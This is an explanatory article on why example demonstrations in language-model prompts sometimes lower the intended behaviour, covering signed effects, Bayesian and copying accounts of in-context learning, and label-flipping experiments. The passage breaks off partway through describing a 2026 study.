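# When examples in a prompt push a language model away from the intended behaviour

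## What it means for examples to backfire

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone, while the weights stay the same. A common way to cause it is to put a few example questions in the prompt, each with the kind of answer the prompt's author wants. The author hopes that the model's next answers will resemble the examples, but sometimes they resemble them in the wrong respect. Examples sometimes backfire, meaning that the wanted behaviour becomes rarer than it was without them.

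### The parts of a prompt

Before a chatbot answers, software joins all the messages in the conversation into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and adds markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The last marker usually opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes its answer after it. *Chat templates*, a guide to this step from Hugging Face, a company that publishes widely used software for running models, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The model has no separate memory of the conversation; as Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains, it rereads the whole conversation for each answer.

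The sequence usually starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service, such as a role, some rules and a required format. The user's earlier messages and the model's replies follow in order, and the user's latest question comes last.

A developer can put examples in the standing instructions, marked off with tags, or present them as earlier turns in the conversation. OpenAI's *prompt engineering* guide recommends the first method, and its usual order is the assistant's identity, then instructions, examples and background material. In the second method, the developer invents a question and a reply and formats them exactly like a real exchange, so nothing in the text shows that the exchange never took place. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, recent Claude models no longer accept a half-written final answer to continue from, but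 they still accept assistant messages that a developer adds elsewhere in the conversation.

### Demonstrations, for tasks and for conduct

Such an example is called a demonstration. It pairs an input with a response to show the model what to do. OpenAI gives three for sorting product reviews. Praise for a pair of headphones is labelled "Positive", a lukewarm remark about battery life and cheap ear pads "Neutral", and a complaint about customer service "Negative". The model then labels a new review.

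Most of the vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who presented OpenAI's GPT-3 model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Each demonstration is a shot. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt a handful. In symbols, a prompt with K shots runs

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_K, y_K, x

where each x is an input and each y the response that the author wants for it. The model has to supply the missing y for the final x. Brown and colleagues typically set K between 10 and 100, since GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, describe models that take in up to several million, enough for hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Many-shot is the name for prompts on that scale, though people now use it for anything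 from dozens upwards, and the longest of GPT-3's "few-shot" prompts would qualify.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training. If demonstrations mainly pick out something the model can already do, they may backfire by picking out the wrong thing. The Bayesian account of in-context learning makes this idea precise.

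Sorting reviews is a task with a right answer, but people also use demonstrations to shape conduct, such as how frank or cautious a model is and what it declines to do. They have done so since the first general-purpose assistants. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got models that had learned only to predict text to act as a helpful assistant by placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. Two team members had written the conversations ad hoc. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, which Askell and colleagues attributed to the "personality" the prompt conveyed.

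Developers no longer rely on prompts alone for this. They also post-train the model, adjusting its weights towards the answers they prefer (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). Examples in a prompt now mostly act on a model that already has established tendencies, so its starting behaviour is rarely neutral. Examples are still widely used, and Anthropic counts them among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure in its current models. Researchers also continue to study in-context alignment, which tries to make untuned models behave well through examples and no training, for instance in *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025). Examples are attractive because someone who cannot retrain a model or define tact in rules can still write five tactful replies.

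### The signed effect

Suppose a firm wants its assistant to admit when it does not know something, so it writes five demonstrations of the assistant doing this. The target behaviour, meaning the behaviour that the prompt's author wants to make more likely, is admitting ignorance on questions that the model cannot answer. With the demonstrations in the prompt, the assistant does this 60% of the time.

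That figure alone reveals nothing about the demonstrations. If the rate without them was 40%, they helped. If it was 75%, they did damage. The quantity of interest is the signed effect:

signed effect = rate of the target behaviour with the demonstrations − rate without them

For a test set of N questions this becomes

S = (1/N) × Σ [p_D(q) − p₀(q)]

Here p_D(q) is the share of answers to question q that show the target behaviour when the demonstrations D are present, and p₀(q) is the share when they are absent. Estimating each share requires repeated answers to the same question, because a model's output is partly random. The model, the system prompt and the question must be the same in both conditions. Demonstrations backfire when S is below zero by more than chance variation between runs would explain.

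*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction for many kinds of cue, including few-shot examples, but judges backfire in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a rate and its complement. The two scales agree about direction on a single question but can disagree when averaged over several, because log-odds stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. For example, if one question goes from 50% to 60% and another from 99% to 95%, the average change is +3 percentage points but about −0.6 in log-odds. Readers therefore need to know the scale to interpret a claim of backfire. Percentage points are easier to read, and they measure what a user would notice.

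The starting rate also limits what a test can detect. If a model already behaves as intended 98% of the time, examples can raise that rate by at most two points but can lower it by up to 98. If the rate starts at 2%, it can fall by only two points, so a backfire is hard to detect.

### Five outcomes

People say that examples "backfired" about several different disappointments. The firm's assistant can illustrate them, with invented figures and a starting rate of 40%.

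| Outcome | What happens to the assistant | Backfire in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The rate stays at 40% | No |
| Weaker effect than hoped | The firm wanted 90%; the rate rises to 55% | No |
| Reversal against the no-example baseline | The rate falls to 25% | Yes |
| Reversal only in combination with another instruction | Demonstrations alone raise the rate to 55%. A written rule alone raises it to 80%. Rule and demonstrations together give 65% | Yes |
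| Off-target effect | The rate rises to 90% as planned, but the assistant now apologises in every answer | No |

Only the two reversals have a signed effect below zero. The evidence in the following sections falls into these five outcomes, and the distinction matters when deciding whether to add examples. A prompt writer whose examples have no effect may need more of them, since too few can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, according to Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*. Adding more of the same is poor advice when the examples push the model away from the intended behaviour.

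The reversal in combination is the easiest to miss. The firm's demonstrations are worth +15 points on a bare prompt and −15 points beside the written rule. A tester who compares the finished prompt (65%) with a bare one (40%) sees a gain of 25 points and concludes that everything in the prompt is working. The harm appears only against the prompt that keeps the rule and drops the demonstrations. In symbols, with I for the instruction, the pattern is

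p(I and D) − p(I) < 0, while p(D) − p(neither) ≥ 0

Google Cloud tells developers to always include clear instructions with their examples, so anyone who follows that advice could encounter this reversal.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful geometric way to distinguish a weak effect from an off-target one in requests to rewrite a text. It treats each measurable property of the text, such as length, formality or reading difficulty, as one dimension of a space. The request defines a line from the original text to the desired one. Error along that line is miscalibration, meaning too little or too much of the requested change. Movement at right angles to the line is a side effect. Miscalibration can be measured as a fraction of the requested change. The firm asked for a rise of 50 points and got 15, so it missed by 35/50, or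 70%. That figure doesn't measure side effects, which is why Chang and colleagues object to single-score benchmarks.

Some off-target effects are welcome, such as the caution that nobody wrote into the 14 invented conversations. Others could be worse than most backfires, for example if a set of examples fixed the firm's problem but also made the assistant contemptuous of its users. Whether an effect counts as off-target or as a backfire depends on what the author set out to change. A loss of accuracy is an off-target effect if the demonstrations were meant to teach a layout, but a backfire if they were meant to raise accuracy.

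### When the average conceals reversals

The signed effect is an average over questions, and a healthy average can contain many reversals. Take 100 test questions, each of which draws the target behaviour half the time when there are no demonstrations. Now add the demonstrations. On 70 of the questions the rate rises by 20 points, to 70%. On the other 30 it falls by 20 points, to 30%. The signed effect is

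0.70 × (+20) + 0.30 × (−20) = 14 − 6 = +8 points

The overall rate rose from 50% to 58%, so the demonstrations worked by the definition above. But they lowered the rate on 30% of the questions, each by as much as they raised it on any other question.

Statisticians know this problem from medicine and social policy. *What's the Harm?* (2022) defines an individual treatment effect as a person's outcome under a new treatment minus the same person's outcome under the old one. Anyone for whom the difference is negative counts as harmed, and the share of such people is the fraction negatively affected. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out that comparing averages, even within a subgroup, is not enough to determine that fraction. Nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, but a tester can put the same question to a language model repeatedly, with and without the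 demonstrations, and estimate the effect on each question. Noise alone will still make the effect look negative on some questions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) studies vectors that alter a model's internal activations instead of its prompt, and it calls an input "anti-steerable" when the vector moves the model's behaviour the wrong way.

How much the 30 questions matter depends on what they have in common. If they are scattered at random, a user who asks about everything gains overall. If all 30 concern medicine, a clinic that uses the assistant only for medical questions sees a signed effect of −20 points, so the demonstrations backfire outright. The +8 applies only to one particular mixture of questions. It falls to zero when half the questions are the reversing kind, and to −4 when 60% are. Two testers using different mixtures can therefore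 correctly report a gain and a backfire from the same demonstrations.

### Four suspected causes

Researchers suspect four mechanisms. Label insensitivity means that a model's answers barely change when someone replaces the answers in the demonstrations with wrong or random ones, so the part meant to show the intended behaviour may have little effect. Format copying means that the model reproduces the demonstrations' wording, length or layout instead of their point. Anthropic advises developers to vary their examples enough to keep Claude from picking up unintended patterns. Contrast means that a judgement shifts away from earlier examples, as when a petty theft looks trivial after a list of murders; a shift towards them is called assimilation. Persona inference means that the demonstrations suggest a coherent character who would give such answers, and that character's other traits then influence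 the model's answers on unrelated topics.

Not all of these mechanisms predict a backfire. Label insensitivity alone should produce either no effect or one that doesn't depend on the answers in the demonstrations. Format copying would most likely produce off-target effects, and would cause a reversal only where the copied format interferes with the target behaviour. Contrast directly predicts a reversal. Persona inference could produce almost any of the five outcomes, depending on the character the model infers, so it is the hardest of the four to refute. Several mechanisms can also operate in one prompt, so a signed effect near zero may combine a gain from imitation and a loss from contrast that cancel out.

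## Theory: examples as evidence about what is wanted

The most developed theory of in-context learning treats each demonstration as evidence about what is wanted. A language model can continue a prompt in many ways, and demonstrations shift weight towards the ones that best predict the demonstrations. On this view, an example supports every hypothesis about the task that predicts it, including ones its author never thought of. Examples can backfire when they support one of those hypotheses more strongly than the intended one.

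### Inference over hidden concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, begin with a model's training documents. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. They call the hidden property that gives a document this consistency its concept. A model learning to predict text has to work out the concept from the opening sentences, because the later ones depend on it.

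Now suppose a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". No real biography jumps between people like that. The pattern of name and nationality is still recognisable, though, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account the prompt taught the model nothing new and only picked out a concept from its training. In symbols,

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

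where the sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. The last factor is the model's belief in a concept. "Belief" here means a weight that helps to predict behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, as the number of examples grows, this weight concentrates on the concept they share, and the predictions then become as accurate as they can be. The main condition is that the examples distinguish the shared concept from every other one, which requires the information in each example to outweigh the confusion caused by unnatural jumps, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples help because they carry more information per jump. That information comes from the inputs as well as the answers, so the questions a developer happens to choose are also evidence.

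The proof also assumes that the model already has the right concept. Xie and colleagues tested this by training small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five known concepts, then giving them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. A developer who wants behaviour that matches nothing in the model's training may therefore gain little from adding examples. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of the theory for any number of concepts, in which belief ends up on whichever available concept makes the examples most probable.

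Examples also backfired with the artificial text. With twelve concepts and more predictable text, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, though accuracy could recover as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that a prompt's odd layout distracts the model at first. Adding examples can reverse this kind of backfire, but it worsens the kind worked through below.

### From odds to a dose curve

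A model of "belief dynamics" turns the general idea into a formula for the dose curve, the rate of a behaviour plotted against the number of demonstrations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reduce the possibilities to two: a target concept c, such as a particular persona, and its complement c′, which covers everything else. Bayes' rule gives each concept a weight proportional to its prior (its weight before any examples) times its likelihood (the probability it gives to the examples x). Dividing one weight by the other gives

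p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. Say the prior odds are 1 to 50 and each example is twice as probable under c as under c′. Six independent examples multiply the odds by 2⁶ = 64. The odds become 64 to 50, which is a probability of 56%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each example adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

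Bigelow and colleagues then make two assumptions about the likelihood ratio. The first is that a concept loses log-likelihood in proportion to the number of answers it gets wrong. All the demonstrations match c, so c loses nothing, while c′ loses the same amount for each of the N examples. The second is that later examples count for less. Earlier studies of long prompts had found that predictions improve as a power of the number of examples, so the n-th example contributes A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of N examples gives roughly

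A × N^(1−α) / (1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ is shorthand for A/(1−α). If b stands for the log prior odds, then

log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

p(c | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + γN^(1−α)))

Bigelow and colleagues added the discount for later examples to match how models behave. It doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, which would count independent examples equally.

The second formula describes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Take invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5:

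| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log posterior odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Belief in c | 2% | 5% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The S comes from the way log-odds stretch near 0% and 100%. The first four examples add ten points here and the next twelve add 38. Someone who stopped at four might conclude that the examples hardly work. The crossover, where c overtakes c′, comes at

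N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is 16 in this case.

The "dual nature" in the title refers to a second way of changing belief, which is to add steering vectors to the model's activations. Bigelow and colleagues computed each vector as the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. In their model, steering adds a constant to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change of prior, while examples act as evidence. With the invented values, adding 2 to the log-odds lowers the crossover from 16 examples to 4, and subtracting 2 raises it to 36.

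### The test on personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They wanted behaviours that a model rarely shows by default but can imitate well. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer was yes to half and no to the rest, so a model could not reproduce the persona by always giving the same answer.

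They used 25 prompt sizes, from 0 to 128 shots, and drew 100 random sequences of examples for each. Repeating this at 29 steering strengths gave 725 average rates per model and data set. They fitted four numbers to these rates: b, γ, α and the strength of the steering effect. The correlation (r) between predicted and observed rates on held-out data, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters, or weights), 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. A check on the larger Llama-3.1-70B also gave 0.98, and the persona emerged after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

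These figures are impressive for such a simple formula, but the test was narrower than it seems. The held-out data were steering strengths, so when the formula predicted the curve at one strength, it had already been fitted to every prompt size at other strengths. The r = 0.98 therefore shows that steering shifts the curve in a regular way, not that a tester could try five examples and predict the effect of a hundred. A high correlation is also easier to get when many of the rates are close to 100%, as they are here once the model has adopted the persona. Finally, the formula fits averages over many random prompts, whereas a developer has one particular set of examples.

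Other formulas produce similar curves. Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian law and three alternatives with no Bayesian assumptions to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law did better on small networks trained on artificial text when it had to predict a whole curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best formula. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of language models is compatible with Bayesian inference, and say that they have not proved more than that.

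### When an unintended concept fits better

With only two concepts, a dose curve can't rise and then fall, because if the examples favour c, adding more of them pushes the log-odds further in the same direction. Examples can help at first and then do harm only if there is a third concept.

Consider again the firm that wants its assistant to admit when it doesn't know something. Suppose that all its demonstrations happen to be medical questions. They fit the intended concept, an assistant that is candid about its ignorance on every topic. They also fit an assistant that is cautious about medicine and confident about everything else. The second concept fits them better, because it predicts the medical subject matter as well as the admission, while the first spreads its probability over all topics. The firm then tests the assistant on general questions. The figures are invented:

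| Concept | Prior | Likelihood per example | Rate of admitting ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: ordinary assistant | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Intended: candid on every topic | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Unintended: cautious only about medicine | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Any real passage of text has a probability far below 0.2, but only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. For simplicity, every example counts equally.

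With two examples the three weights are 0.90 × 0.2² = 0.036, 0.08 × 0.4² = 0.0128 and 0.02 × 0.6² = 0.0072. Dividing each by their total, 0.056, gives beliefs of 64%, 23% and 13%. The expected rate of admitting ignorance is then

0.64 × 0.5 + 0.23 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.1 ≈ 0.55

The same calculation for other numbers of examples gives:

| Examples | Belief in default | Belief in intended | Belief in unintended | Target rate | Signed effect |
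|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.53 | – |
| 1 | 80% | 14% | 5% | 0.54 | +1 point |
| 2 | 64% | 23% | 13% | 0.55 | +2 points |
| 4 | 24% | 34% | 43% | 0.48 | −5 points |
| 8 | 1% | 13% | 86% | 0.22 | −31 points |

The intended concept's prior is four times the unintended one's, so it gains more from the first examples. But each example multiplies that advantage by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the advantage is gone by the fourth example. A developer who tried two examples, saw a small improvement and added six more of the same kind would make the assistant much worse than it was with no examples.

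By the same arithmetic, if a written instruction made the unintended concept ten times less probable at the outset, that concept would overtake the intended one fewer than six examples later than it otherwise would. The instruction lowers the starting probability only once, while each further example adds evidence for the unintended concept. Arora and colleagues infer something similar about post-training, which lowered the prior on unsafe behaviour in one model but did not stop long runs of harmful demonstrations from bringing it out. Changing the examples works better. Suppose the firm replaces two of its eight medical examples with questions about tax and history, to which the unintended concept gives a likelihood of only 0.1, while the other two likelihoods stay the same. The target rate with eight examples then rises from 0.22 to 0.81.

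Some experimental evidence suggests that priors determine what ambiguous examples mean. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen demonstrations that two rules explained equally well. In one case, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. The two rules give different labels to a positive restaurant review, and both versions strongly favoured sentiment. More examples of the same kind would not help someone who wanted the model to label by topic, because both rules would fit them equally well, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.

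Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less obvious rule, such as the length of a review or its punctuation. Averaged over tasks, the version trained to follow instructions followed that rule on 30.5% of the test items. Including examples that fitted only that rule raised the figure to 51.6%. These results show that a model can settle on a concept the prompt's author didn't intend, but they can't show that examples backfired, because there was no comparison with a prompt that had no demonstrations. The models are also several generations old. So far, the full pattern of help followed by harm is only a prediction of the theory, which these experiments don't test.

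### Copying without a concept

A rival account explains the effect of examples without assuming that the model infers what they have in common. A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt and A appears again, some of these heads, called induction heads, make B more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, well beyond literal repetition. They would make an answer from the examples more likely whether or not it was correct.

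Copying would make the firm's demonstrations fail differently. If every reply in them began with the same apology and a suggestion to see a doctor, the assistant might repeat both when someone asked about tax. Rewording the replies should fix that, but under the inference account it would help little if every question were still medical.

Several observations could separate the two accounts:

| Observation | Prediction if the model infers a concept | Prediction if it copies |
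|---|---|---|
| The right answer appears nowhere in the prompt | Examples still help | Examples help little |
| A researcher disables the induction heads | Most of the effect survives | Most of the effect disappears |
| The examples change their wording but keep their rule | The effect survives | The effect shrinks |
| The test concerns a trait that the examples never show | The trait shifts along with the concept | The trait stays as it was |

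In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different attention heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. Adding that encoding to a model's activations can get the model to do the task without any demonstrations. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy sharply. Disabling induction heads while sparing the leading function-vector heads lowered it only about as much as disabling heads at random, at least in models above a billion parameters.

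Earlier work reached the opposite conclusion largely because it instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter for that improvement. The two kinds of head are also related, since many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that induction heads, along with other kinds of head, help form the task encoding.

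The first observation requires tasks such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the answer, Cairo, is not in the prompt to copy. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn such tasks with much less practice at copying. They trained a billion-parameter model in the ordinary way and a second one that got no credit for predicting tokens it could have copied. The second model was far worse at repeating random sequences, but its average accuracy on 34 tasks with five demonstrations each was nearly the same as the first's (19.5% against 20.6%).

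Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the demonstrations by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1%, so a good part of its apparent learning of the task was copying. The second model scored 22.1% under the same restriction. Both models are weak by current standards, and the main comparison used one training run of each. Still, copying seems to contribute to in-context learning without being necessary for it.

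In *Belief or Circuitry?* (May 2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues tried to decide between the accounts more directly. They showed Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of unrelated nouns. Each sequence traced a random walk over a hidden map, either a 4×4 grid or a ring of 16 words, and the model had to predict a valid next word. When the prompt mixed the two maps equally, the model's activations represented both at once, in separate directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying local transitions would have blended them. When they transplanted late activations from a run on one map into a second run on the other, the predictions switched to the first map, even for pairs of neighbouring words that the prompt in the second run had never contained.

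That last result is weaker than it seems, because the transplanted activations came from a prompt containing a long walk through the first map, and the model could have picked up those pairs there by copying. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that both processes operate together. They also report a dissenting analysis, published earlier in 2026, in which Arditi argues that induction heads alone explain the original finding on such maps. For ordinary few-shot tasks, the evidence from disabled heads makes it hard to defend the view that models only copy. That evidence shows that models encode the task, but it doesn't show that they weigh one task against another as Bayes' rule requires.

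### How far the theory reaches

There is direct evidence that language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin. Imagining further tosses shouldn't change the forecast on average, because imagined tosses contain no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether this holds for models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most passed when they generated 25 further tosses, but the forecasts drifted more often with 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from Bayesian learning on short written records of symptoms and diseases. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

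The three-concept example can still hold despite this, since it requires only that weight generally tends to move towards concepts that fit the examples better. The order of the demonstrations is more of a problem. It makes no difference in the three-concept example, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. But in the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. A prompt could therefore backfire in one order and work in another, and the simple odds calculation would not predict which order works.

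The fits themselves also have limits. Bigelow and colleagues considered only binary concepts, so their model cannot represent the unintended third concept that produces a late reversal. *Stories in Space* (2026) proposes a richer version in which belief moves through a structured space of concepts as a story unfolds. Most of the persona results also come from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are very small by the standards of late 2026. The 70-billion-parameter model took on a persona quickly, which suggests that reversals, where they occur, may need fewer examples in larger models.

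The most serious difficulty is that researchers usually name the concepts after seeing the behaviour. The three-concept example has seven adjustable numbers (two priors, two likelihood ratios and three target rates) and produces a curve with only five points, so some explanation based on an unintended concept would fit almost any dose curve. The explanation becomes testable if someone names the concept in advance and uses it to predict other behaviour. One such prediction is that the firm's assistant should become more cautious about new medical questions while it becomes more confident about tax.

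Reading belief from a model's internal state would be another independent check. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), researchers fed a model statements typical of one of three personas and expressed its activations as a mixture of the three. The correct persona's share averaged 0.96 by the end. But the researchers chose the three personas beforehand and required the shares to add up to one, so this method would not identify a persona they had not included.

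## Experiments that change the labels

The theory treats every part of a demonstration as evidence, but it doesn't settle how much a model takes from the answers and how much from the inputs and layout. Researchers test this by keeping the inputs fixed and changing only the answers. They mostly use classification tasks, where each answer is a short label that is easy to make wrong in a controlled way. For film reviews, the main variants look like this:

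| Labels in the demonstrations | "A joy to watch" | "I left halfway through" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative |
| Random | either, by chance | either, by chance |
| Flipped | negative | positive |
| Unrelated | foo | bar |

Accuracy in these experiments normally means agreement with the true label, even when the demonstrations teach the opposite.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by a surprisingly small 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (only six for the two largest models), normally with 16 demonstrations. They ran each model with two methods. The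 direct method chooses the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method chooses the label that makes the input most probable. In follow-up tests on nine datasets, even demonstrations with only wrong labels gave better scores than no demonstrations.

Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for the direct method, but by at most 2 for the channel method. Prompts that listed only inputs, or only labels, did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and how to pair the two, and that the rule connecting a text to its label comes from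 training.

If models were this insensitive to labels in every case, the firm that wants its assistant to admit ignorance could not rely on its five demonstrations. They would teach the assistant what such a reply looks like, but not when to give one.

### When correct labels matter

Random labels are not all wrong. In a task with two labels, about half of them are right by chance. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, therefore varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the results:

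accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × share of correct labels

The slope β₁ measures how sensitive a model is to the labels. Averaged over 17 classification datasets, it was about 0.31, so accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. At that rate, going from all correct labels to half correct would lower accuracy by about 15 points, far more than the average loss in the earlier study. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 across datasets. On one set of hate-speech data, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

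Part of the disagreement comes from tasks that were too hard for the models. Yoo and colleagues found that the slope was below 0.1 mainly where a model could barely do the task even with correct labels, so wrong labels had little accuracy to remove. Min and colleagues noted that several of their models, run with the direct method, did no better than guessing on many datasets. Averaging over such datasets makes models look less sensitive to labels than they are on tasks they can do. Models were also less sensitive to labels when run with the channel method or given a more detailed description of the task.

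Later results support this reading. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) flipped the labels in prompts for LLaMa and Falcon models. When a model did better than chance with correct labels, it usually did significantly worse with flipped ones. Labels should matter most when the model has not learned a rule for the task in training. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested such a case by having the model track positions on a map that existed only in the prompt. Random answers in the demonstrations lowered accuracy substantially.

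### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test than random ones because they follow a consistent rule that contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per label and flipped an increasing share of the labels. Measured against the original labels, a model that ignores the flips keeps its accuracy, one that guesses at random falls to 50% on a two-label task, and one that consistently follows the new rule falls towards zero.

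Averaged over six tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Small models' accuracy barely changed and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meaning of labels emerges as models get larger. Training on instructions weakened this ability. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-trained versions never fell below chance. The instruction-trained versions were, however, better at learning unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar".

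The divide by size looks less clear in newer models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations:

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
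| Duplicate questions | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

A model of this size clearly doesn't ignore flipped labels. One flipped example lowered its sentiment score by only 5 to 10 points, but eight lowered it by more than 40. Still, the model had not adopted the new rule, since its answers matched the flipped label only about half the time. In the duplicate-question task, the model scored far higher with flipped labels than with no examples, so the rest of the prompt must have helped.

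Krishna Kumar argues that small models cannot flip their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate isn't evidence, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, so it would be zero for any model. The roughly even split on sentiment better supports a partial shift, which more examples might complete. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also reports that some models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels. Bigelow and colleagues ran their belief-dynamics model on flipped financial sentiment. It predicted well how the effect changed with the number of examples (r = 0.96), but the flip needed substantially more examples than a persona did. In their model, this means that a label's ordinary meaning has a strong prior.

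In the most informative recent test, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories using written definitions from researchers' codebooks. For each new text, the prompt also included the most similar examples from a labelled collection. In one version, the team swapped two common labels in those examples, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", but left the definitions unchanged.

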